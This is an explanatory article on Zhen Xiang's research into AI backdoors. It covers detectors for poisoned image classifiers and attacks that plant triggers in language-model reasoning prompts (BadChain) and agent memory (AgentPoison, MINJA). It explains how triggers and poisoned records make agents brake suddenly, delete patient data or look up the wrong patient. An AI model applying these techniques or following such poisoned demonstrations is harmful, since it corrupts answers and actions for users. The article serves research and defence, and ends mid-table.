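# Zhen Xiang on backdoor attacks against LLM reasoning and agents

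## Zhen Xiang's career and his methods for detecting backdoors in trained models

Zhen Xiang is an assistant professor in the School of Computing at the University of Georgia. He studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in an AI system and later triggers with a chosen signal. His early papers, written with colleagues at Pennsylvania State University and the University of Illinois, give methods for finding backdoors in image classifiers that someone else has trained. He has since co-written attacks on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and on software that runs on them. BadChain attacks language models through examples in a prompt, and AgentPoison and MINJA attack the software through stored records. He also co-wrote GuardAgent, a defence for such software.

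Xiang earned a bachelor's degree in electronics and computer engineering from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2014, then a master's in electrical engineering from the University of Pennsylvania. He finished his doctorate at Penn State in 2022 under David Miller and George Kesidis. His own page and the University of Georgia's AI institute list the doctorate as electrical engineering, but Georgia's School of Computing lists it as computer science. He was a postdoctoral researcher in Bo Li's Secure Learning Lab at Illinois from 2022 to 2024 and joined the University of Georgia in the autumn of 2024. While at Illinois, he wrote on his page that his long-term goal was "theory-based defense approaches and security standards for safety-sensitive applications". His clearest attempt at a theory-based defense is CBD, a detector with a mathematical guarantee.

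### Basic concepts

In an early experiment, described in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) added 1,000 images to the 50,000 used to train a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each added image showed an automobile under a faint overlay and was labeled "truck". The trained network then classified about 97% of new automobile pictures with the overlay as trucks. It classified about 91% of ordinary pictures correctly, which made it about as accurate as a network trained on clean data.

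The overlay is the trigger, and the backdoor is the planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. Inserting the mislabelled images is poisoning, which means adding or altering data that a model learns from or consults, to change its behaviour. The attack success rate (97%) is the share of test cases in which the attack has its intended effect, and the benign accuracy (91%) is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. High benign accuracy makes a backdoor hard to notice, because a buyer who tests the network on ordinary pictures sees nothing wrong. The intended effect differs from paper to paper. It is a wrong label for a classifier and may be a wrong answer or a harmful action for a language model, so the resulting success rates are not comparable.

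Every such experiment also needs a threat model, a description of what an attacker can see and change and what they want. Here the attacker knows how the network learns and can add images to its training data, but does not know what defence the user will run. The attacker wants the network to classify automobiles as trucks without anyone noticing.

Describing attacks on language models requires a few more terms. A demonstration is a worked example placed in a prompt for the model to imitate, such as a solved sum before an unsolved one. In chain-of-thought prompting, the demonstrations spell out the reasoning steps (three boxes of four pens make twelve, five are gone, seven remain), and the model then reasons in steps too. An agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools. For example, an agent asked about a patient's last blood test might write a database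 query, run it and report the result. Agent memory is a set of records of past tasks, or a knowledge base, from which an agent retrieves entries to guide a new task. To find the relevant entries, the system turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and looks for embeddings that are close together, as those of "last blood test" and "latest lab result" would be. A guard agent checks another agent's proposed actions against stated rules and can block them, for instance a query that would show billing records to a nurse.

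### Detection without the training data

Post-training detection means deciding whether a finished model has a backdoor without seeing its training data. Xiang and his supervisors had in mind phone app users, who receive a classifier without its training data, and owners of old systems whose data nobody kept. These defenders have the network and a small set of clean, labelled images. Any trace of the attack is in the network's weights, the numbers set during training, but defenders can't read a trigger directly from them.

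The Penn State method measures how small a change is enough to make the network misclassify images. A single overlay that makes a clean network classify nearly every automobile as a truck has to be large, but a tiny one is enough in a poisoned network because the trigger is itself such an overlay. For every ordered pair of classes, the detector searches for a small overlay that causes at least 80% of the clean images in the first class to be classified as the second. With ten classes, there are 90 pairs. The detector takes the reciprocal of each overlay's size, so the smallest overlays give the largest numbers. It then fits a Gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, to the 81 smallest reciprocals, since at most nine pairs can belong to an attack with a single target class. If the largest of the 90 reciprocals would have less than a 5% chance of arising under that distribution,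 the detector flags the network as poisoned and uses the overlay for that pair as an estimate of the trigger.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on 25 networks per setting. The basic version detected 92% of attacks that started from a single class and all that started from nine, with no false alarms on 25 clean networks. Neural Cleanse, one of the first detectors of this type, detected only 36% and 16% in the two single-class settings. It relies on the attacker poisoning images from every class except the target, which a careful attacker has good reason to avoid.

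The Penn State method had an assumption of its own, about how the trigger enters the image. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, tested it under the name PT-RED against triggers that replace a patch of pixels outright, and on CIFAR-10 it caught between 13% and 23% of them. Their alternative, also written MMBD, appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024 and does without any guess at the trigger's form. It works on the logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives each class before it converts them to probabilities. For each class *c* it searches the whole space of possible images, including ones that look like static, for the largest lead that *c* can reach over its nearest rival:

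max over *x* of [ g_c(*x*) − max over *k* ≠ *c* of g_k(*x*) ]

A class whose largest lead is far out of line with the others is the suspected target. Its lead is so large because the network overlearns the trigger, which looks much the same in every poisoned image, while real birds vary in shape and lighting. Suppose that training a linear classifier gives every image a lead of at least τ for its label. A clean picture of an automobile then scores at least τ higher as an automobile than as a truck. With the trigger added and the label changed to truck, the same picture has to score at least τ higher as a truck. The trigger alone therefore changes the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ, twice the minimum lead for an ordinary image.

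MM-BD needs no clean images. On CIFAR-10, it detected between 77% and 100% of attacks across ten settings, raised false alarms on 13% of clean networks, and took about 27 seconds per network, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse. It is less effective when the overlearning is weak. Wang and colleagues tested it against an attack that leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct, and it detected six in ten backdoors when the attack success rate was 65% and one in ten when the rate was 11%. They acknowledge that false alarms can occur when one class greatly outnumbers the rest in the training set, and that the search, which adjusts images in small, continuous steps, may work poorly on text.

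Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, trace further errors to classes with very distinctive features. Such a class can reach a large lead even in a clean network, and in a poisoned one it can rival the target class and so hide it. They penalise the search whenever it draws on a class's own features, which leaves the trigger as the main source of any large lead. With this method, the defender again needs clean images.

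Miller, Xiang and Kesidis gathered much of this work in a textbook, *Adversarial Learning and Secure AI* (Cambridge University Press, 2023). It begins with deep learning and statistical anomaly detection, then covers small image changes that fool a classifier at test time. Most of the chapters are about backdoors, including defences before, during and after training, and attacks on 3D scans and on models that predict prices. The last chapters cover poisoning that only lowers accuracy and attacks that copy a model by querying it. The book includes Python projects for students throughout.

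### CBD and its certificate

The evidence for all these detectors is experimental. They caught the attacks their designers tried, but an attacker with a new kind of trigger may get past them, as the patch triggers got past PT-RED. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), a NeurIPS paper, introduced the first backdoor detector with a certificate, a proved condition under which the detector is sure to catch an attack. The paper assumes that the attacker may control all of training. The defender has the finished classifier and a small clean dataset, but no training data, no images with the trigger, and no trustworthy classifier for the same task.

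For each class, CBD picks one clean image that the network labels correctly, makes 1,024 copies of it with Gaussian noise of strength σ, and records the share of copies that the network assigns to each class. It then averages each class's share over all the chosen images. The largest average is the local dominant probability.

Suppose there are four classes, with one image from each. In a clean network under modest noise, nearly all noisy copies of each image stay in their own class, so each class receives about a quarter of the total and the statistic is near 0.25, its lowest possible value. Now suppose a backdoor targets class 4. A useful trigger still works under some noise, so the network assigns a whole region around each triggered image to class 4. If the trigger is also small, that region includes some points near the clean image. If half the noisy copies of the other three images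 now land in class 4, its average share rises to (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.625.

The right threshold for the statistic depends on the task, and the defender has no good clean network to compare with. CBD therefore trains a set of clean "shadow models", usually 100, with the same architecture as the suspect network but on the defender's own small dataset, and computes the statistic for each. With so little data, the shadow models are poorly trained, and some of them have very high values that would make the threshold too high. CBD can exclude a share β of the highest values as outliers. It then converts the suspect network's rank among the rest into a *p*-value and raises an alarm at 0.05 or below. With 100 shadow models and no outliers excluded, the suspect has to exceed 95 of them to raise an alarm; if CBD excludes 20, it has to exceed only 76 of the remaining 80.

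The certificate connects this alarm to two properties of the trigger. Its size Δ is the distance between an image with the trigger and the same image without it. Its robustness π is the share of noisy copies of a triggered image that the network still assigns to the target class, taken for the worst of the chosen images. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the classifier that is least favourable to the detector for a given π: one with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the trigger. Even then, noisy copies of the clean image fall in the target class with a probability of at least

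1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−π) + Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The local dominant probability cannot be lower than this floor. If the floor lies above the calibration threshold *s*, the value that a suspect must exceed, the alarm has to go off. Solving for the size gives the condition in the theorem:

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1−*s*) − Φ⁻¹(1−π))

With σ = 0.5 and *s* = 0.4, the bound on trigger size is about 0.95 for a trigger that keeps its effect in 95% of noisy copies, and about 0.39 for one that keeps it in 70%. A trigger of size 0.75 is therefore covered only in the first case, where its floor is 0.56, well above the threshold. In the second case its floor is 0.16, which is below the threshold. (On a CIFAR-10 picture, a size of 0.75 amounts to changing every colour value by about 1.4% of its range.) The certificate is thus more likely to cover triggers that are both faint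 and reliable, which are the ones an attacker would want.

A defender cannot evaluate this formula for a suspect network, because Δ and π are properties of a trigger the defender has never seen. The guarantee instead applies to classes of attack. If CBD raises no alarm, the defender may conclude that any backdoor of the kind it covers is either larger or more fragile than the inequality allows, but not that the network is free of backdoors.

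### Results and limits of CBD

To measure how much the certificate covers, Xiang and colleagues trained 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks on each of four image datasets. The triggers were random patterns of size 0.75 or less. A backdoored network counted only if its attack success rate reached 90% and its benign accuracy fell by no more than two points.

| Dataset | Attacks detected | Attacks certified | False positives |
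|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers, 10 classes) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals, 10 classes) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs, 200 classes) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

"Certified" attacks are those that satisfy the inequality, and CBD detected all of them, as the theorem requires. The rates are the best over the values of σ and β that the experiment tried, so a defender who has to choose these values in advance should expect somewhat lower rates. The drop on TinyImageNet matters because that dataset is the closest to the variety of real photographs. The clean networks there classified only 47% of images correctly, and the shadow models were trained on at most 50 images per class.

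A second experiment used three well-known trigger types and set σ by a rule that needs only the shadow models. With a fifth of the calibration values discounted, CBD caught 89% of attacks on average, compared with 68% for Neural Cleanse and 83% for K-Arm, neither of which provides a certificate. The certified share ranged from 15% for small patches on traffic signs to 100% for faint checkerboards on two datasets. A patch may cover only four pixels, but it changes them so much that it is large by the theorem's measure.

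False alarms on CIFAR-10 rose to 25% in that experiment, for a reason that follows from a second theorem, which bounds the false-positive rate. With many shadow models, the bound approaches α + (1−α)β, where α is the alarm level of 0.05 and β is the fraction of shadow models that CBD discounts. The bound is therefore 5% when CBD discounts none and 24% when it discounts a fifth. It also depends on the assumption that shadow models tend to have higher values of the statistic than properly trained clean networks do. Xiang and colleagues confirmed this on all four datasets, and it is plausible because a badly trained network has irregular boundaries between its classes. But a defender facing a new task cannot check the assumption without good clean networks, which are unavailable under the threat model.

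CBD covers only attacks with one trigger and one target class, and it misses fragile triggers. For example, it can neither detect nor certify WaNet, a published attack that warps each image slightly and in a different way. Xiang and colleagues answer that such triggers rarely survive in practice. When they added noise to copies of each incoming image and took a majority vote, WaNet's success rate fell quickly with little loss of accuracy. They hope that two kinds of proof will eventually cover all backdoors together, one guaranteeing that strong backdoors are detected and the other that weak ones fail during training. But the second kind requires a defender who controls the training, and the user of a phone app doesn't control it.

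No certificate of this type can cover every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. CBD works by querying the model, so such a backdoor must lie outside its certified region, with a trigger that is too large or breaks too easily under noise. Other researchers have applied the same mathematics to training data in *RPP* (2026), a certified method for finding poisoned samples before any model learns from them, which helps whoever holds the data.

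The experiments also share the field's common weakness of relying on easy datasets. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while only about 20% of the papers used the much harder ImageNet-1K. When they reran a selection of defences, good results on the easy datasets did not carry over to realistic ones. CBD's results on TinyImageNet are consistent with this.

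CBD's theorem and tests both concern image classifiers. The method does not transfer directly to language models, because adding Gaussian noise is well defined for pixels but not for words. Even a better detector for language models would not solve the whole problem, because an attacker can poison a prompt or an agent's memory without changing the model's weights.

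## BadChain: experiments on poisoned reasoning examples in prompts

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, ICLR 2024) presented an attack on language models that alters only the prompt. Older methods are hard to use against commercial models because companies such as OpenAI keep the weights and training data private and let customers use the model only over the internet. But anyone who can get between the customer and the model can change the prompt.

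BadChain works through the demonstrations in a chain-of-thought prompt. The attacker picks some of them, adds a trigger to each question, inserts an extra step after the correct reasoning, and changes the answer to whatever follows from that step. If a clean demonstration consists of a question *q*, reasoning steps *x*₁ to *x*_M and an answer *a*, the poisoned version is

[*q* + *t*, *x*₁, …, *x*_M, *x*\*, *a*\*]

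where *t* is the trigger, *x*\* the extra step and *a*\* the wrong answer. The attacker also adds the trigger to the question that the user wants answered. In the paper's arithmetic example, the question asks for a GDP forecast and the correct result is 20.8284. The model works this out, multiplies it by 2.1 as the poisoned demonstrations did, and reports about 43.74. If the question lacks the trigger, the model should skip the extra step and answer correctly.

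### Why the extra step matters

An earlier attack also poisoned demonstrations but changed only the answers. It works on simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Xiang and colleagues tested two versions of it on reasoning problems, one with bare answers and one with correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Neither exceeded 18.3% success in any test. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the version with reasoning succeeded against GPT-4 in 4.8% of cases, while BadChain succeeded in 97.0%.

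The explanation in BadChain is that a few examples can easily change how a model interprets a label, but can't easily override a whole chain of coherent reasoning. A model that has just worked out 20.8284 tends to report 20.8284, and a demonstration whose answer contradicts its own working looks like a mistake. The extra step removes the contradiction by giving the model a rule to apply after the ordinary reasoning.

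To check this, Xiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger while it solved the poisoned problems. In most cases, its responses linked the trigger to the multiplication and added that the step would not apply in normal circumstances. When it was given the earlier attack's demonstrations, its responses identified no significant role for the trigger, though they did flag some of the answers as wrong. A model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong, so this is weaker evidence than the increase from 4.8% to 97.0% produced by adding the step.

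### Results on four models

The experiments covered six benchmarks. For the three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, the harder MATH, and ASDiv), the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by 2.1. For CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the attacker wanted the letter after the correct one, and for StrategyQA, which has true-or-false questions, the opposite answer. In the last benchmark, Letter, the model has to give the last letters of several words in order, and the attacker wanted them reversed.

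Xiang and colleagues used standard chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency, which samples ten answers and takes a majority vote. They used two kinds of trigger, a short string of symbols and a rare phrase. The success rates below are their averages over all these settings. The accuracy figures are averages of their results for the same models without an attack.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate |
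|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 66.4% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.0% |

These success rates measure how often the backdoor took effect, normally because the model carried out the inserted step. A stricter measure counts only responses that give the exact target answer. On MATH, the backdoor took effect in 82.4% of cases for GPT-4 with standard prompting and the symbol trigger, but the model gave the target answer in only 47.1%. To give the target answer, GPT-4 first had to solve the problem, and it solved 71.5% of the problems without any attack. The backdoor also took effect in 82.4% of cases for Llama 2 on MATH, but that model gave the target answer in 5%. The first measure is enough unless the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

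On true-or-false questions, the stricter measure can overstate an attack's success, because every ordinary mistake matches the target answer. The earlier attack scored 31.9% on this measure against GPT-3.5 on StrategyQA, although there was no sign of a backdoor.

Benign accuracy hardly changed for GPT-4 on most benchmarks, but it fell more for weaker models on hard problems. With the symbol trigger and standard prompting, accuracy on MATH fell from 59.6% to 42.6% for GPT-3.5 and from 33.6% to 19.3% for Llama 2, drops that an attentive user might notice.

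### Are stronger reasoners more vulnerable?

Xiang and colleagues conclude from these results that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. Others have repeated the idea, including the 2025 survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, which calls the effect paradoxical. The original evidence comes from four models from 2023, and they do not fit the pattern perfectly, since PaLM 2 was less accurate than GPT-3.5 but slightly more vulnerable.

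The paper's other argument is that self-consistency, which improves reasoning, raised the success rate or left it unchanged in 41 of 48 comparisons. But a majority vote strengthens whatever answer is already most common, even when the reasoning is no better. If each of ten independent samples had an 80% chance of showing the backdoor, a majority would show it about 97% of the time.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, reran the attack on five Llama models and reported a clear link between model size and vulnerability, which it says BadChain acknowledged. On GSM8K, the attack's success rate rose from 82.5% for the smallest Llama 2 to 99.2% for the largest Llama 3. On CSQA, however, it was 22%, 89% and 13% for the three sizes of Llama 2, from smallest to largest, and on StrategyQA it fell with size, from 95% to 57%.

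The GSM8K result has a further problem. Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Purity*, point out that this benchmark poisoned all eight demonstrations for GSM8K, so the models never saw an ordinary solution. Accuracy on clean questions fell to 4% or less. A model that applies the extra step to every question, with or without the trigger, has copied a pattern but has no backdoor in the usual sense. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) repeats the claim about stronger models and has the same flaw on GSM8K, where GPT-4o's accuracy on clean questions fell from 72.5% to 4.6%. Its attack success rates on GSM8K were almost equal for GPT-3.5 (79%) and GPT-4o (80%).

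Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, should be a better test. Xue and colleagues ran BadChain on two reasoning models and one ordinary model, all with 8 billion parameters, and poisoned only half of the GSM8K demonstrations. One of the reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama, is a Llama model trained further on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

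| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | StrategyQA | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (ordinary) | 84% | 37% | 68% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Llama (reasoning) | 29% | 28% | 39% | 47% |
| Qwen3 (reasoning) | 63% | 69% | 90% | 78% |

Xue and colleagues stress that Qwen3, the better reasoner of the two, was much easier to manipulate. But BadChain succeeded only about a third as often against R1-Distill-Llama as against the ordinary Llama, even though R1-Distill-Llama solved more GSM8K problems without an attack. They also list a limit of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) per output, which may have cut off some of the longer reasoning before the extra step could appear.

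In a newer test, *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) found almost no difference between models. The inserted step appeared in 82% of cases for GPT-OSS-20B, 84% for the much weaker Llama 2 13B and 87% for Qwen3-14B. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B was between 87% and 90% in another of the paper's experiments, so gaps of a few points between models mean little.

Two studies without backdoors give indirect evidence, but their results conflict. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps and invented facts into the reasoning of nine open models. The models mostly recovered and reached the right answer, and larger models were more reliable. *Process or Result?* (2025) altered the results of calculations in the reasoning given to reasoning models and found that the models tended to adopt the false numbers. BadChain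 works because its demonstrations present the wrong step as a rule, and neither experiment included such demonstrations.

None of these tests settles the question. The comparison between Llama 3.1 and R1-Distill-Llama comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning training, and its results go against the claim on three of the four benchmarks. The best-supported part of the claim is almost true by definition. The target depends on the correct answer, so a model that solves more problems will hit the exact target more often.

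### Defences

Post-training detectors such as CBD cannot find BadChain because they examine the model, which the attack leaves unchanged. Screening the training data also fails, since the attack never touches it. A defence has to target the prompt or the reasoning that the model produces from it.

Xiang and colleagues tried two defences that scramble the demonstrations before they reach the model. One shuffles the order of the reasoning steps, and the other shuffles all the words in them. On GSM8K with GPT-4, shuffling steps cut the attack's success rate from 97.0% to 37.7%, and shuffling words cut it to 0.4%. But on clean prompts, shuffling steps cut accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%, and shuffling words cut it to 53.5%, so using either defence on every prompt loses most of the benefit of the demonstrations.

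The paper calls both defences ineffective overall, which is too harsh for the commonsense tasks. Shuffling words reduced the attack's success rate to 5.3% on CSQA and 0.7% on StrategyQA, and accuracy on clean prompts fell by only about four points. Word order in a demonstration probably matters less for a question about everyday facts than for a calculation.

Later defences examine the model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2024) has the model reason through a question and then checks whether that reasoning supports the original answer. It assumes that a backdoor leads straight from the trigger to the target answer, so the reasoning will contradict that answer. BadChain avoids the contradiction because its wrong answer follows from the inserted reasoning step. When Truong and Le tested this defence on GPT-OSS-20B, BadChain still succeeded in 60% to 64% of cases.

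Their own method trains the model in two stages. In the first, it learns from example responses that identify the trigger and the odd reasoning step, ignore both, and solve the problem. After this stage, the model wrongly flags 13.4% of clean inputs. The second stage trains it to prefer a normal answer to a false alarm, which reduces that figure to 1%. The full method cut BadChain's success rate to below 1% on all three models, and GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on clean GSM8K questions fell only from 93.9% to 91.7%.

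The evidence that this works on new triggers is weaker than it looks, because the two test triggers that Truong and Le describe as unseen also appear in the paper as examples of the triggers used for training. A more convincing result is that models trained on arithmetic still detected 93% to 97% of the malicious steps in multiple-choice questions, where the step takes a different form. The method requires access to the weights, so a company could apply it to its own model but its customers could not.

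Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to mark suspicious questions and isolate harmful steps. The gains on reasoning models were small. For Qwen3 on GSM8K, the attack success rate fell from 62.8% to 58.9%.

### What the attacker must control

The main objection to BadChain is that its threat model requires the attacker to control both the demonstrations and the user's question. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DarkMind* that conditions like these make such attacks a "severe yet largely theoretical threat". Xiang and colleagues had described two situations in which the conditions hold. A user may get help from a malicious third-party prompt engineering service, or an attacker may compromise a chatbot or a formatting tool and intercept prompts on their way to the model. They point to a freelance marketplace where people sell prompts, but report no case of a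 seller planting a trigger.

The prompt service is the more convincing of the two. It could supply demonstrations that do well in the customer's tests and fail only on questions it chooses, provided it also handles those questions and can add the trigger. Someone who has taken over a chatbot could often change the model's replies directly, and would then have little need for a backdoor.

In a test on 100 questions per benchmark, Xiang and colleagues kept the trigger at the end of each demonstration's question but moved it within the user's question. The attack's success rate on GSM8K fell to 6% with the trigger in the middle and 10% with it at the beginning. On CSQA, StrategyQA and Letter, it stayed above 90%. This barely weakens the attack as the paper defines it, because an attacker who edits the question can put the trigger at the end. But an attacker who controls only the demonstrations,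 and hopes the trigger will appear in the user's question by chance, would probably fail on arithmetic.

The number of demonstrations also matters. Guo and colleagues gave BadChain a single demonstration and measured a success rate of about 10% on arithmetic and commonsense problems. They contrast this with the original 97%, although only their rate is based on exact target answers.

DarkMind, their own attack, works without changing the user's question. It assumes that a malicious developer publishes a customised chatbot with hidden rules in its instructions. Something in the model's own reasoning, such as an arithmetic operation, triggers these rules. The attack was most effective on o1, the most accurate of the five models tested. This fits the idea that stronger reasoners are more vulnerable, but DarkMind relies on explicit instructions, and a model that follows instructions well would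 probably follow bad ones too.

Other researchers have returned to planting the backdoor in the model's weights, while still targeting its reasoning. *BadThink* (2025) trains a model to reason at needless length when it sees the trigger. On a set of mathematics problems, the reasoning grew more than seventeenfold while the answers stayed consistent, which slows responses and raises the victim's computing costs. BoT, which the 2025 survey also describes, makes the model answer without reasoning first. Unlike BadChain, these attacks need access to the model's training, but they work on any user's prompt that contains the trigger, without poisoned demonstrations.

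## AgentPoison and MINJA: experiments on poisoned agent memory

BadChain requires an attacker who can edit the prompt. An agent with a memory adds the records it retrieves to its own prompt as demonstrations, so anyone who can get misleading records into the memory can influence the agent. In a NeurIPS paper, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) presented AgentPoison, an attack that adds such records directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presented MINJA, which gets the agent to write the records itself. Xiang is a corresponding author of the MINJA paper.

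### How AgentPoison works

Agent-Driver, one of the agents that Chen and colleagues attacked, plans a car's movements. Each query describes the car's speed and the objects around it. The agent retrieves the stored drives whose embeddings are closest to the query's and adds them to the prompt, along with what the car did in each. The language model proposes an action by following these examples, and a planner turns the action into a path for the next few seconds.

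In the attack, a few of the stored drives contain a short trigger phrase and end in a sudden stop. When a new query contains the same phrase, the agent retrieves those drives, the model imitates them, and the car brakes hard for no reason. Without the phrase, the agent retrieves ordinary drives and behaves normally. To make the model associate the phrase with stopping, Chen and colleagues added it to real drives that already ended in a stop, so they did not have to falsify any actions for this agent.

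Retrieval is the hard part, because a memory may hold thousands of records and the few poisoned ones must rank first for any query that contains the trigger. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the trigger's wording with four aims. Queries that contain it should have embeddings far from those of ordinary queries, so that ordinary records do not outrank the poisoned ones. These embeddings should also be close to one another, so that a new query with the trigger is close to the poisoned records. The retrieved records should lead the model to the target action, and the whole query should still read naturally.

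The two aims about embeddings can be written as formulas. Let *E* be the function that computes an embedding, *q* + *t* a query with the trigger added, and *c*₁, …, *c*_N the centres of the clusters that ordinary records form. Then

distance = average over *q* and *n* of ‖*E*(*q* + *t*) − *c*_n‖

spread = average over *q* of ‖*E*(*q* + *t*) − *Ē*(*t*)‖

where *Ē*(*t*) is the mean embedding of all the sample queries with the trigger. The attacker wants a large distance and a small spread. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, that ordinary records clustered around (1, 0) and (3, 0), and that two sample queries with the trigger fell at (2, 9) and (2, 11). The distance is then about 10 and the spread is 1. Another query with the trigger would probably land near (2, 10) as well, where all its closest neighbours are poisoned.

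### What AgentPoison's success rates measure

The tests covered two agents besides Agent-Driver. ReAct answers questions by consulting passages from Wikipedia, and EHRAgent answers questions about patients by writing code that searches a hospital database. Each agent ran with two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and two kinds of retriever, the component that computes embeddings and finds the closest records. Developers train a "contrastive" retriever separately, to place related texts close together, and an "end-to-end" retriever jointly with a language model. The rates below are averages over the four combinations of language model and retriever.

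| Agent | Poisoned records | Retrieval | Target action, once retrieved | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 of 23,000 (0.09%) | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 4 of 10,000 (0.04%) | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% |
| Health records | 2 of about 700 (0.29%) | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% |
| All three | | 81.2% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

The AgentPoison abstract reports an average attack success rate of over 80% on each agent. Of the three overall averages, only the retrieval rate is above 80%, and it is well below that on the question-answering agent. The average rate for actual harm is 62.6%. The abstract also gives the share of poisoned records as below 0.1%, which is wrong for the health agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) correctly quotes the retrieval and final rates separately, but repeats the 0.1% figure.

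The three rates don't measure successive steps in which the agent retrieves poisoned records, then produces the target action, then does harm. If they did, the final effect could never exceed the product of the other two rates. For the GPT-3.5 driving agent with the contrastive retriever, that product is 80.0% × 68.5%, or 54.8%, and the reported final effect is slightly higher at 56.8%. For the Llama 3 health agent with the end-to-end retriever, the product is 96.7% × 7.7%, or 7.4%, and the reported final effect is 68.9%.

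Definitions in the paper's appendix explain the gap. For the health agent, the target action is a statement in the model's reasoning that it will delete a patient's data, while the final effect is a delete command in its code. Llama 3 must often have written the command without announcing it. GPT-3.5 tended to announce the deletion without writing the command. With the contrastive retriever, it announced the deletion in 97.9% of the cases where retrieval succeeded, but only 58.3% of all cases ended in a delete command.

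Retrieval also counts as successful only if every retrieved record is poisoned, so an agent that imitates one poisoned record among several raises the final effect but not the retrieval rate. This probably explains another result for the Llama 3 health agent, this time with the contrastive retriever. A trigger chosen by BadChain's method had a retrieval rate of 31.1%, compared with 100% for AgentPoison's, yet both had a final effect of 65.6%.

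For the question-answering agent, the final effect is a wrong or unhelpful answer, so ordinary mistakes inflate the rate, as they can in BadChain's tests on true-or-false questions. The main table gives no final-effect rate for agents that weren't attacked, but the accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. With Llama 3 and the end-to-end retriever, the agent normally answered 51.0% of questions correctly, so it failed on 49.0%. AgentPoison's final-effect rate in that setting was 72.5%, which suggests that the attack added about 24 percentage points. A failed attack supports this estimate, since the trigger chosen by BadChain's method retrieved the poisoned records only 1.2% of the time in that setting but still had a final-effect rate of 45.1%.

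The measure of the attack's final effect on the driving agent has a similar weakness. The paper's main text gives a collision as an example of this effect, but the test counted a success whenever the planned path over the next three seconds strayed from the correct one by more than a set amount, which can happen without an attack.

An accidental delete command is much less likely, so the health agent provides the clearest evidence that AgentPoison works. With Llama 3 and the end-to-end retriever, AgentPoison had a final effect of 68.9%, compared with 8.2% to 19.7% for four other methods of choosing a trigger. However, this agent answered only 32.8% of ordinary questions correctly before the attack, which is too low for hospital use.

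Benign accuracy changed little across the tests, falling by at most four points. The attack relied on both geometric terms, as intended. When Chen and colleagues tested the GPT-3.5 question-answering agent with the contrastive retriever, dropping the distance term cut retrieval from 65.5% to 25.5%, and dropping the spread term cut it to 38.6%. The objective of producing the target action was less clearly useful, since dropping it raised the final effect on the matching health agent from 58.3% to 83.6%. Filtering out oddly worded queries or rephrasing them weakened the attack in some tests but did not reliably stop it.

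### MINJA: poisoning through ordinary queries

Dong and colleagues object that attackers often have no access to an agent's memory or to other people's queries. Their attack, MINJA, assumes an ordinary user who can only send queries and read the replies. After a task, many agents store the query along with their own reasoning, and they may later retrieve that record for anyone who asks something similar. The MINJA attacker exploits this by sending queries that lead the agent to reason wrongly about a chosen subject and store the result.

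In the health example, the stored reasoning treats one patient's data as if it belonged to another. When someone later asks for the first patient's prescription, the agent retrieves the misleading records, follows their reasoning and looks up the wrong person. The attacker doesn't need to add a trigger to this later query because anyone asking about the patient has to give the patient's number, which serves as the trigger.

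Dong and colleagues tested the attack on EHRAgent, a shopping agent called RAP and their own question-answering agent. In each setting they chose nine pairs of a victim term and the term that should replace it, such as two patients, two medicines or two products. For the question-answering agent, the attacker instead wanted a wrong answer letter whenever a chosen word appeared in a multiple-choice question. The researchers submitted 10 or 15 attack queries per pair, shuffled among 30 or 50 benign ones. Injection success is the share of attack queries that got the agent to produce the misleading reasoning. Attack success is the share of later victim queries whose answers contained that reasoning.

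| Agent and data | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, MIMIC-III (patients) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health, eICU (medicines) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
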